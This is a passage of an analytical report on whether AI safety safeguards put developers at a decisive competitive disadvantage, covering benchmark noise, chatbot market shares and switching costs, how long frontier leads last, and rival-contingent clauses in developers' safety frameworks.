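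On these figures, a two-point penalty would hurt a developer more than a 3 percent surcharge but would be far from decisive. The calculation assumes that buyers would accept a lower score for exactly the discount the regression implies, which is doubtful. Developers set the prices, and models with higher scores often cost more to run, so part of the 4 percent may reflect costs rather than what buyers would pay. The elasticity comes from hosts of open-weight models, whose customers may behave differently from other buyers. Demirer and colleagues also warn that a gain from 20 to 21 points may not be the same improvement as one from 60 to 61.

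Benchmark scores alone explain only about 10 percent of the variation in log prices. Models with the same score can differ in price by up to 100 times, which would be very strange if buyers chose mainly by score and price.

### Most use goes to models below the top

In December 2025 the best model on the index scored above 70. Among models with a score, about 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to those that scored 60 or less, and the typical token went to a model that scored 44. Customers who accept a gap of ten points or more to save money are unlikely to abandon a cheap model because it scores one point lower.

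But these customers accepted the lower score in exchange for a lower price. If a safeguard lowers a developer's score by two points and a rival charges the same price, the developer's customers get no discount to make up for the lower score. Customers also moved to better models as prices fell, and the median score of the models they used rose from 30 to 44 points during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues.

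How much quality customers buy depends on the work. Requests about programming went to models with an average score of 51, compared with 32 for translation. Willingness to pay is harder to predict. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (making websites rank higher in search results), but only 16 cents for legal work, slightly less than for translation. Most legal work on OpenRouter evidently went to cheap models, though some law firms may buy the best model at almost any price to check contracts.

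Customers also disagree about which model is best. Models with similar overall scores led in different kinds of work, and Google's models led in just over half of the categories. An overall score is a poor guide for a customer with one task, so a small change in that score should matter less to them than a change in the ability their task needs.

Launches of new models are a more direct test of whether a high rank attracts customers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models when it came out in 2025, but its release caused no sudden drop in the use of rival models. It gained customers gradually while the use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off, though an earlier trial version may have spread out the effect of the launch. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded without being near the top of the rankings because it was fast and cheap. Claude 4 Sonnet had better benchmark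 results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many customers switched when Anthropic released it, but a substantial number stayed with the older model.

Surveys of business buyers add little evidence about the effect of small differences in benchmark scores. The a16z survey found that most of Anthropic's customers used its newest models, and surveys by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put the company ahead in business spending. Both results are consistent with buyers caring about performance, but neither shows what those buyers would have done if Claude had scored a point or two lower. Both sponsors also invest in the AI industry.

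### Differences too small to measure

Many of the differences on a leaderboard could be luck. If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work it might do, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model succeeds on 80 percent of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.5 points if each takes a different set of tasks. A tester would need roughly 6,300 tasks for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

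Giving both models the same tasks helps, because neither can get an easier set. Suppose each model succeeds on 80 percent of 500 tasks, but on 10 percent of the tasks only one of them succeeds. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points. If one model is truly one point better, the other will still score higher about a quarter of the time.

The Intelligence Index has thousands of questions, but several of its tests are small. A test of work in a computer terminal has 66 tasks and a physics test has 40, and each counts for 10 percent of the index. If models succeed about half the time on each test, the standard error of the whole index is roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points, depending on how much repeating the same tasks reduces it. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that is scored differently, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. When two models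 take the same tasks, much of the error may cancel out in the difference between their scores.

In the summer of 2026, Opus 5 led the index with 61 points, followed by Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines benchmarks differently, ranked the three in the opposite order. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI put GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Fable 5 with 161 and Opus 5 with 159 on its own scale. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 (145.3 to 148.5) overlap, so the order of those two is also uncertain.

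The same model can also get very different scores as the tests change. Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63 points in August, when Artificial Analysis updated its grading and one of the tests. Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in the autumn, and its *Claude Opus 5* then listed the model at 44. Raschka (2026), who records these scores, warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. A business that bought only models with at least 60 points would have accepted Opus 5 in August and rejected it in November.

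Scores also depend on how the test is run. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on the same benchmark and averaged 55 percent, plus or minus 3, which differed from the scores others had published. It attributes the discrepancy to differences in settings, such as the wording of the prompt. In an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent on its ARC-AGI-3 test with its standard software and at 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI.

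OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. If every model fails those tasks, a 3-point lead on the remaining tasks shrinks to about 2 points in the published score.

### Buyers who follow the ranking anyway

Small differences in score can still hurt a developer if buyers treat the ranking as exact. A manager may find it easier to defend buying the top-ranked model than to explain standard errors to a board, and a company that tries only three models won't learn that the fourth was just as good. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 within three. When models are this close, losing one or two points can keep a developer off a shortlist.

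Suppose two equally good models compete for first place on the shared set of 500 tasks, so each has a 50 percent chance of scoring higher. If a safeguard lowers one model's true success rate by one point, its chance of coming first falls to about 24 percent. If every customer bought the top-ranked model, its developer's expected sales would fall by about half, which would make the one-point penalty decisive. If only a fifth of customers bought that way and the rest split evenly between the two models, the developer's expected market share would fall from 50 to about 45 percent.

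Noise in the test helps the careful developer, because on a perfectly accurate test any penalty would always put its model second. On this test, a penalty of 0.2 points, about what Fable 5 lost to refusals on Vals AI's overall index, still leaves the model a 44 percent chance of coming first.

In late 2025, about nine tenths of the use on OpenRouter went to models at least ten points below the best, so customers who buy only the top-ranked model can't have accounted for much of it. Other customers may still have followed the ranking when choosing among models at a similar price. But models with similar scores often differed widely in price. In July 2026, the average task on the index cost $2.75 with Fable 5 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer who chose Fable 5 for its one-point lead paid more than two and a half times as much per task.

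## Whether people leave the chatbot they already use

Whether a safeguard drives consumers away from a chatbot depends on what they would gain and lose by switching, which is also what a business weighs before changing supplier.

Suppose a safeguard makes a chatbot 5 percent less useful, and a subscriber to a $20 monthly plan values the loss at $1 a month. A rival sells the same product without the safeguard. A subscriber who looks a year ahead would gain $12 by leaving, so leaving makes sense only if the switch costs them less than $12. For someone who values an hour of free time at $20, that means opening an account, learning the new app and explaining their preferences again in less than 36 minutes.

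| Loss of usefulness | Value per month | Value over a year | Longest switch worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $0.60 | $7.20 | 22 minutes |
| 5 percent | $1 | $12 | 36 minutes |
| 10 percent | $2 | $24 | 72 minutes |
| 50 percent | $10 | $120 | 6 hours |

These figures apply to someone who values the plan at exactly its price. Someone who would pay $60 rather than go without it loses $3 a month from the same 5 percent, and would leave if switching cost less than $36. Someone who already has a rival's app on their phone may face almost no switching cost.

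### Visits, users and subscribers

ChatGPT is the largest chatbot on every common measure, but estimates of its share in 2026 range from under half to four fifths. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives it 56.4 percent of visits to chatbot websites in September, using data from the web analytics company Similarweb. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian news report on a study by the marketing agency Graphite, gives it 81.4 percent of AI assistant traffic for July to September. Graphite also used Similarweb's data but included mobile apps. It counted about 61 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, ten times the number of web visits alone.

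PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* gives a third measure, the number of users. It cites the app data company Sensor Tower, which estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in May, or 46.4 percent of the global total. Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent. Combined with Graphite's visit counts, these shares would mean that the average ChatGPT user makes nearly ten times as many visits as the average Gemini user. The real difference is probably smaller, because people also use Gemini inside other Google products, and visit counts may miss that use.

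*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a June survey of 1,999 American chatbot users by Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound. Zou asked which chatbots they had used in the past month and which they relied on for most of their tasks. The table's first two columns of figures are worldwide, and the other three are based on this survey. The last column multiplies each chatbot's share of users by the proportion of them who pay for it themselves.

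| Chatbot | Web visits | Web and app visits | Used in past month | Main chatbot | Pay for it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 21% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 9% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 8% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.5% | no figure | 35.0% | 4.1% | 3% |
| Grok (xAI) | 2.3% | 1.9% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 1% |
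| Meta AI | no figure | no figure | 20.5% | 0.6% | no figure |

Claude has fewer than half as many users as Gemini in this survey, but nearly as many who pay for it themselves.

### Losing share without losing users

ChatGPT had 86.6 percent of web visits to AI chatbots in January 2025 and 71.8 percent that October, according to PPC Land. By September 2026 its share had fallen another 15 percentage points, but its monthly visits had hardly changed. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports a peak of just over 6 billion in October 2025, and Infobae reports 5.9 billion for September 2026. Over the same period, Gemini gained about 1.5 billion monthly visits and Claude about 850 million. Rivals therefore took nearly all the growth in visits.

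The same thing happened in American mobile apps during 2025. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent, but Kantrowitz reports that the market grew by 152 percent. If that growth refers to daily users, the number of people using ChatGPT each day rose by about 65 percent.

A total can stay steady while people leave, if newcomers replace them. Subscription records can reveal these departures because they follow the same people over time. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracks Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, a loss of about 3.6 percent a month. Among those who also paid for Claude, 72.5 percent were still paying for ChatGPT, a loss of about 5.2 percent a month.

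At the lower rate, about 35 percent of subscribers would stop paying within a year, so a subscription alone does little to keep people paying. Some of them probably kept using the free version. The panel may also miss some cancellations, which would make the true share higher. But only about one in eighteen ChatGPT subscribers also paid for Claude, so most would have had to start a new subscription to get a paid alternative.

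### Habit, memory and manner

People may stay with a chatbot because it was the first one they used. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed 388 people, mostly from online technology communities. On a five-point scale, those who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher than those who had come from a competitor. This could reflect habit, but people who have tried several chatbots may also be harder to please.

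Brand also matters, especially to people with no experience of a product. In the survey by Zou, 54 percent of people who knew ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted chatbots. The equivalent figure was 60 percent for Gemini and 41 percent for Claude, though 76 percent of Claude's users ranked it in their top three. Using Claude may increase trust in it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. If use does increase trust, a careful developer without a famous name has to get people to try its product before its reputation can help.

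Stored history can make it hard to switch chatbots. In the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it had already stored that he was crazy about birds. Giving Claude the same information might take him a whole day, which he considered "just too annoying". If his time is worth $20 an hour, eight hours would be worth $160, which is more than he would lose in a year if his chatbot became half as useful. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching gets harder over the years, and that the difficulty becomes emotional as well as practical when people have confided in a chatbot.

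Software can remove much of the practical work of switching. By March 2026, Claude had a feature that imports a user's memories from another chatbot. If an import took ten minutes, that time would be worth about $3.30 at the same hourly rate, and even a 3 percent loss of usefulness would then justify leaving. The feature benefits any developer that offers it, whether or not that developer is careful about safety, and it can't make a new chatbot sound like the old one.

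Some people care a lot about how a chatbot sounds. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmer manner protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. No rival could offer these users GPT-4o, so they had a reason to stay as long as OpenAI kept it available. But a safeguard that noticeably changed the model's personality could drive them away, even if the model remained just as capable.

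### What search engines show about defaults

Outside observers can't easily tell whether people stay with a product because they prefer it or because they never think about leaving. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this for Google and Bing in a field experiment. They recruited American desktop users in 2024, recorded their searches with a browser extension, and analysed the 1,461 who kept it installed for two months. Before the experiment, 96 percent of them mainly used Google.

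In one experiment, economists asked a group of Google users to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2 percent switched to Bing. The economists offered a second group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then asked them to choose again. Of those offered $10, 58 percent switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing afterwards. Most of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected.

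A third group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for only two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, those who had switched still made 46 percent of their searches on Bing. In an exit survey, 38 percent of those who had kept Bing said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching search engines costs users less than half a cent per two weeks, but that 34 percent of users never reconsider their default. They calculate that a choice screen in Chrome would reduce Google's share of desktop search by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would reduce it by 39 points, even though many of the people who ended up with Bing would strongly prefer Google.

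The experiment also tested a loss of quality. For half the Google users in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without telling them. Their clicks on ordinary results fell by about 22 percent, and their opinion of Bing improved much less than the other half's. Yet Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. Since about a third of people who tried Bing kept it, this would be roughly one in ten of those who might have stayed. The data are consistent with no loss or a loss of up to 9 points.

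For a developer worried about a 5 percent loss of usefulness, this is mildly reassuring. But a search engine stores less that a user would miss than a chatbot does, so switching chatbots probably costs much more than half a cent. Inattention probably matters less for ChatGPT, because most of its users chose to visit its site or install its app, and subscribers see a charge every month. Chatbot users also know the alternatives better. Google users in the experiment made 98 percent of their searches on Google, while four in five people in Zou's survey had tried a second chatbot. The experiment also excluded phones, where changing a default may be harder.

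### Chatbots that come with the phone

The search results apply best to Gemini, which Google can promote to people who weren't looking for a chatbot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* suggests that Gemini's rise is due in large part to Google promoting it on Android phones, including with notifications that lead from a search to a Gemini chat.

This kind of placement seems much better at getting people to try a chatbot than at making them rely on it. In the survey by Zou, 68 percent of people who had used ChatGPT in the past month used it as their main chatbot. The figure was 33 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Meta AI, which Meta builds into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Some people may use Meta AI in a messaging app without thinking of it as a chatbot, so the survey could understate its importance.

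In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app. The ruling, a remedy in the US government's antitrust case over web search, still allowed Google to pay for such placement. Phone makers can therefore offer a rival chatbot too, but Gemini may remain the one that users see first. In the search experiment, the chance to choose had much less effect than the default did.

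Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Gemini, including those for a new version of Siri. iPhone owners who talk to Siri don't choose Google's model and may not know they are using it. Few would leave over a safeguard that made the model slightly worse. But Apple can compare models carefully and could move all its users to another supplier when the agreement ends. A developer could therefore lose a very large contract over a small difference that consumers ignore.

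### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

The most visible test of consumer loyalty was QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began in January 2026. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures. Even if all the signers used ChatGPT, they would be about 0.2 percent of its monthly users. The campaign gained far more attention at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

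Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in one day. Claude went from 124th place in Apple's US App Store in late January to first. But ChatGPT's daily app users in the US were only about 2 percent below the previous week, so uninstalls were apparently few to begin with. Its US website visits that Sunday were down 17 percent, though weekends may normally be quieter.

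ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by March 9, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote a study of chatbot app use, says OpenAI's active users stayed "basically flat" while Anthropic's increased sharply (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum*, 2026). He thinks the controversy drew new attention to chatbots in general. Evidently, either many people tried Claude without giving up ChatGPT, or newcomers replaced those who left.

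Claude kept much of what it had gained. Its share of web visits rose from 2.2 to 6 percent in a month and reached 9.6 percent by September, though the later growth may have had other causes. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) instead reports each chatbot's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites. Claude's share of those rose from 0.92 percent in January to a weekly peak of 3.6 percent, then fell to 2.66 percent in April.

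The episode suggests that even a widely publicized grievance leads only a small share of ChatGPT's users to leave quickly. A safeguard could still annoy people more than the Pentagon deal did, because a refusal interrupts their own work. The controversy also led users to a company that had publicly refused a customer on principle, so consumers may sometimes reward such a decision, though this helps a developer little if nobody hears about its safeguard.

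### Second chatbots and first-time users

Someone who already uses two chatbots can move a task from one to the other without quitting either. How common it is to use more than one depends on the definition. According to Kantrowitz, about 20 percent of American chatbot app users used at least two such apps by the end of 2025, up from 5 percent two years earlier. In Zou's survey, 43 percent used different chatbots for different tasks. Among the more technical respondents in the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82 percent used two or more.

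When a chatbot refuses a request from one of these people, its developer may lose only that request. If the user pays a flat subscription and asks another chatbot instead, the developer loses no revenue and saves some computing power. But enough refusals could lead the user to cancel. ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude canceled more often than other ChatGPT subscribers.

Awan and colleagues found that content filtering was one of the most common frustrations with chatbots, and that Grok attracted users through its content policy. But Grok was the main chatbot of only 1.8 percent of American users in mid-2026, so its looser policy has not drawn most people away from chatbots that refuse more.

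First-time users have no history with a chatbot to lose, and they matter a great deal in a growing market. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that visits to chatbot websites grew by 70 percent in the year to May 2026. The increase over the previous year therefore made up about 41 percent of that year's visits, although some of it came from existing users who visited more often.

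An experiment in Zou's survey gives some idea of how people choose when they have nothing to lose by switching. Participants chose between pairs of unnamed plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. Each extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. If losing $1 a month of usefulness has the same effect as a $1 price increase, it would reduce a developer's share of new users from 50 to 49 percent. If the developer kept all its existing users while the market grew by 70 percent over a year, its overall share would end at 49.6 percent. Real newcomers may respond more strongly, since these choices were hypothetical and many people take the chatbot that friends recommend or that ranks first.

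The same experiment found a much stronger dislike of human review, which developers use for safety. Participants would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, more than half the price of a $20 plan. That comes to $134 a year, enough to justify even a fairly difficult switch. Developers often have people check conversations that an automated filter has flagged, which is less intrusive than the general review the experiment described. Most users probably don't know how their chatbot handles human review. About 60 percent didn't know whether it trained on their conversations, and only 18 percent had ever paid for better privacy.

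Such ignorance protects careful and careless developers alike. Few people would leave if Google made Gemini on Android phones slightly more cautious or quietly removed a safeguard. A rival with a safer chatbot would struggle to win over people who never reconsider the one that came with their phone.

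## How long leads last and whether leaders spend them on safety

Chatbot users may never notice that a rival has overtaken the model they use, but companies racing to build the next model watch each other closely. Whether they can spend a few weeks on safety testing without falling behind depends on how long their leads last, which public test scores roughly measure. The scores are better evidence about this race than about competition in either market.

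### A common scale

A single benchmark can't compare models over several years, because early models fail almost every task on a hard test and later ones pass almost every task on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining several dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, from models that took overlapping sets of tests. In simplified form, a model with capability C has an expected score of

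1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the points.

The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When the index began, 5 extra points went with roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled person, before the model fails half the time. By that rule, a model two points behind handles tasks about a quarter shorter.

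### Seventeen changes of leader

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and summer 2026. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

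These numbers make companies' leads look shorter than they were, because they include changes in which a company replaced its own leading model. Those made up 8 of the 17 changes in the dated scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Company in first place | From | Weeks in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 12 |
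| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 29 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 31 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 26 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | at least 12 |

The eight completed periods in the lead lasted a median of 11 weeks, and OpenAI was first for 80 percent of the time they cover. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still led on September 1. But the margins are often tiny. That summer, an earlier edition of the same index had put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Fable 5, which would have ended Anthropic's lead after a month.

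On a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, first place was still changing in November. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### How far behind the followers are

Companies outside the leading group take longer to catch up. Epoch AI first estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by three months and about 7 points. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months and 8 points.

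The September scores suggest a slightly longer lag. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model among them, came out on July 16 and scored 157.3 points. The best closed model in early February had scored lower, and the best one in early March had scored higher, so Kimi K3 was four and a half to five and a half months behind. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

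Even these figures may be too low, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and there is some evidence that open-weight developers do so more. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The private results may overstate the gap, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose bugs can lower the scores.

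Every model that led the index from 2023 on was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so by July 2026 the gap was near the short end of that range. If all the American developers adopted the same four-week delay, their order would stay the same, but their lead over China would shrink by that much.

### Safety costs in weeks

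Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, one point corresponds to about three and a half weeks of progress. The September analysis puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which hardly changes the conversion.

| Safety cost | Index points | Weeks | Share of a leading model's median time on top | Share of a four-month lag |
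|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week's delay | 0.3 | 1 | 14% | 6% |
| Four weeks' delay | 1.2 | 4 | 57% | 23% |
| One index point | 1 | 3.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Two index points | 2 | 7 | 99% | 40% |

Converting a gap in points to a gap in time gives only a rough estimate. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap would take more than six months to close, yet open-weight models lagged by 8 points and by four months. Scores jump when new models come out, so the average gap in points need not match the average gap in time.

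A point on the index is also much larger than a percentage point on one benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a slope a of 0.2. A model that scores about 50 percent on it gains 5 percentage points for each index point, so a safeguard that lowers its score by 2 percentage points sets it back 0.4 index points, or ten days. The curve is flatter near a score of 90 percent, where the same 2 percentage points correspond to about four weeks. These estimates assume the safeguard lowers performance on every test by an equivalent amount. If it affects only one test out of dozens, the loss on the index is much smaller.

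Faster progress widens the performance gap caused by a delay but shortens the time lag caused by a loss of performance. When progress was 8 index points a year, a four-week delay left a developer 0.6 points behind. At the current 15 points a year, the same delay leaves it 1.2 points behind. A two-point loss of performance used to put a developer 13 weeks behind and now puts it 7 weeks behind.

Delaying one of the 17 record-setting models by four weeks, with every other release date unchanged, would have let a rival pass its score before it came out in only two cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A seven-week delay would have done so in six cases. Losing two index points would have been worse, because nine of the 17 models took first place from another company, and five of those nine did so by less than two points.

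A four-week delay would therefore rarely have kept a leading model from reaching first place, though the model would have spent less time there. Losing first place is also much less serious than losing the race or most customers, since most usage on OpenRouter in late 2025 went to models well below the best.

Whether delays add up depends on how the company organizes its work. If it tests a finished model for four weeks while training the next one, it stays four weeks behind where it could have been. If research stops during the tests and each model otherwise takes 20 weeks, it falls another four weeks behind with every model. After two years it would be about 17 weeks behind, which is roughly the lag of open-weight models.

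### Leads that the scores miss

Small leads are hard to measure. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 points, which corresponds to about five months of progress. Tiny score differences can therefore greatly change the measured length of a lead. xAI's Grok 4 came out 12 weeks after OpenAI's o3 and scored 0.15 points lower, a difference too small to measure reliably. No rival scored higher than o3 until Gemini 3 Pro, 31 weeks after o3. OpenAI's lead with o3 lasted 12 weeks if Grok 4 is counted as matching it, and 31 weeks if not.

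A lead can even disappear without a new model. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led it by 66 points to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a revision four days later changed the scores to 57 and 55, and another three days after that put both at 53.

Models with equal scores can also differ as products. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1. DeepSeek's R1 came out five weeks after o1 and scored 3 points lower, a gap of about ten weeks of progress. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a commercial lead can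 evidently last longer than a lead in test scores.

The most important models in the race to automate AI research may be those outsiders can't use. In April 2026, when OpenAI held first place, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners were already using to find software vulnerabilities. The model doesn't appear among the September scores. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Fable 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic was already using a newer model internally. METR estimated that this newer model speeds up the company's AI research about 1.9 times, and perhaps up to 3 times.

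If the lower estimate is right, a safeguard's effect depends heavily on which use of a model it delays. Keeping the model out of Anthropic's own research for four weeks would set the company back about two weeks, because it would lose nearly half of the progress it would have made in that time. Delaying only the public release by four weeks would reduce sales but might not slow research at all, though it would look the same on a public index as a four-week delay in research.

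### What a leader can do with its lead

Many people who worry about AI risk hope that one careful developer will get far ahead, because a company with a six-month lead can spend two months on safety and still be first. In the race models, a leader takes full precautions once its lead is large enough.

OpenAI had some room to delay a release in the spring of 2026. Its GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March, and no rival exceeded its score on the index until Fable 5 in June. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. It could have held that model back for more than six weeks and still ranked first throughout. But it couldn't have known this in April, when Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview. A company that doesn't know how long its lead will last can't safely use all of it. The dates also don't show how much testing OpenAI had already done, so they are not evidence that it chose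 speed over safety.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy, doubts that the size of a lead is useful to forecast, because a lead's effect on safety depends on where it comes from. Suppose two developers would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months. If one speeds up and gets there in 18, it has a six-month lead, and the second still arrives in month 24. If instead one slows down and takes 30 months, the lead is also six months, but there is half a year more for safety research before the second developer arrives.

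Speeding up can also lose the leader part of its lead, because rivals may copy what worked or hurry in response. If the second developer in the example then arrives in month 21, the lead is only three months and the world has also lost three months. Stein-Perlman still thinks a faster leader is good at first sight, provided it doesn't speed up the others and understands the danger well enough to stop in time. A leader that doesn't see the danger has no reason to spend even a long lead on safety.

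Safety researchers can learn more from models that are nearly dangerous than from weak ones, because they can see what the risky systems look like, run experiments on them and work on aligning those particular models. With the same total time, he would therefore rather have more of it near the end. He also distinguishes the current lead, which people can observe, from the lead at the end, which is the one that matters. The leads in the index are all current ones. A developer that uses up a seven-week lead in 2026 may have lost nothing important if the order changes several more times, while a single week could matter greatly at the end.

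Stein-Perlman's objection weakens both the claim that small safety costs can be decisive and the hope for a careful leader. A four-week delay may not affect who wins, even if it uses up over half the median time a model spends on top. But small early delays could add up to a decisive one if research stops each time.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety rules take competition into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more powerful models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

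According to the September scores, Anthropic had no lead on that date. Its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 1.2 points, or about four weeks, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. When Fable 5 took first place in June, it was 0.8 points ahead, or less than three weeks. That lead is hard to call significant when the scores are so uncertain, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have given it a longer lead than outsiders could see. A condition like this can also make a company try harder to get ahead, because it will stop only once it is well ahead. Stein-Perlman noted that developers may have extra incentives to pursue capabilities if they take on the burden of alignment gradually.

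The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a condition about rivals' safeguards rather than their speed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It states that the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

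These two conditions exist mainly because a rival's release can make a safeguard less effective, not because the developer might lose customers. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 people from seriously misusing a model. If a rival releases an equally capable model without protection, and 90 of those people can use it instead, the safeguard stops only 10. A developer might then drop the safeguard even if it cost almost nothing and no customer minded it. So a developer's use of such a clause would not prove that the safety cost was decisive.

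OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall. If two developers followed the same rule, the more careful one could lower its safeguards almost to the other's level, but the other could not then lower its own. Both could lower their safeguards further only if a third developer with weaker safeguards gave them a reason to.

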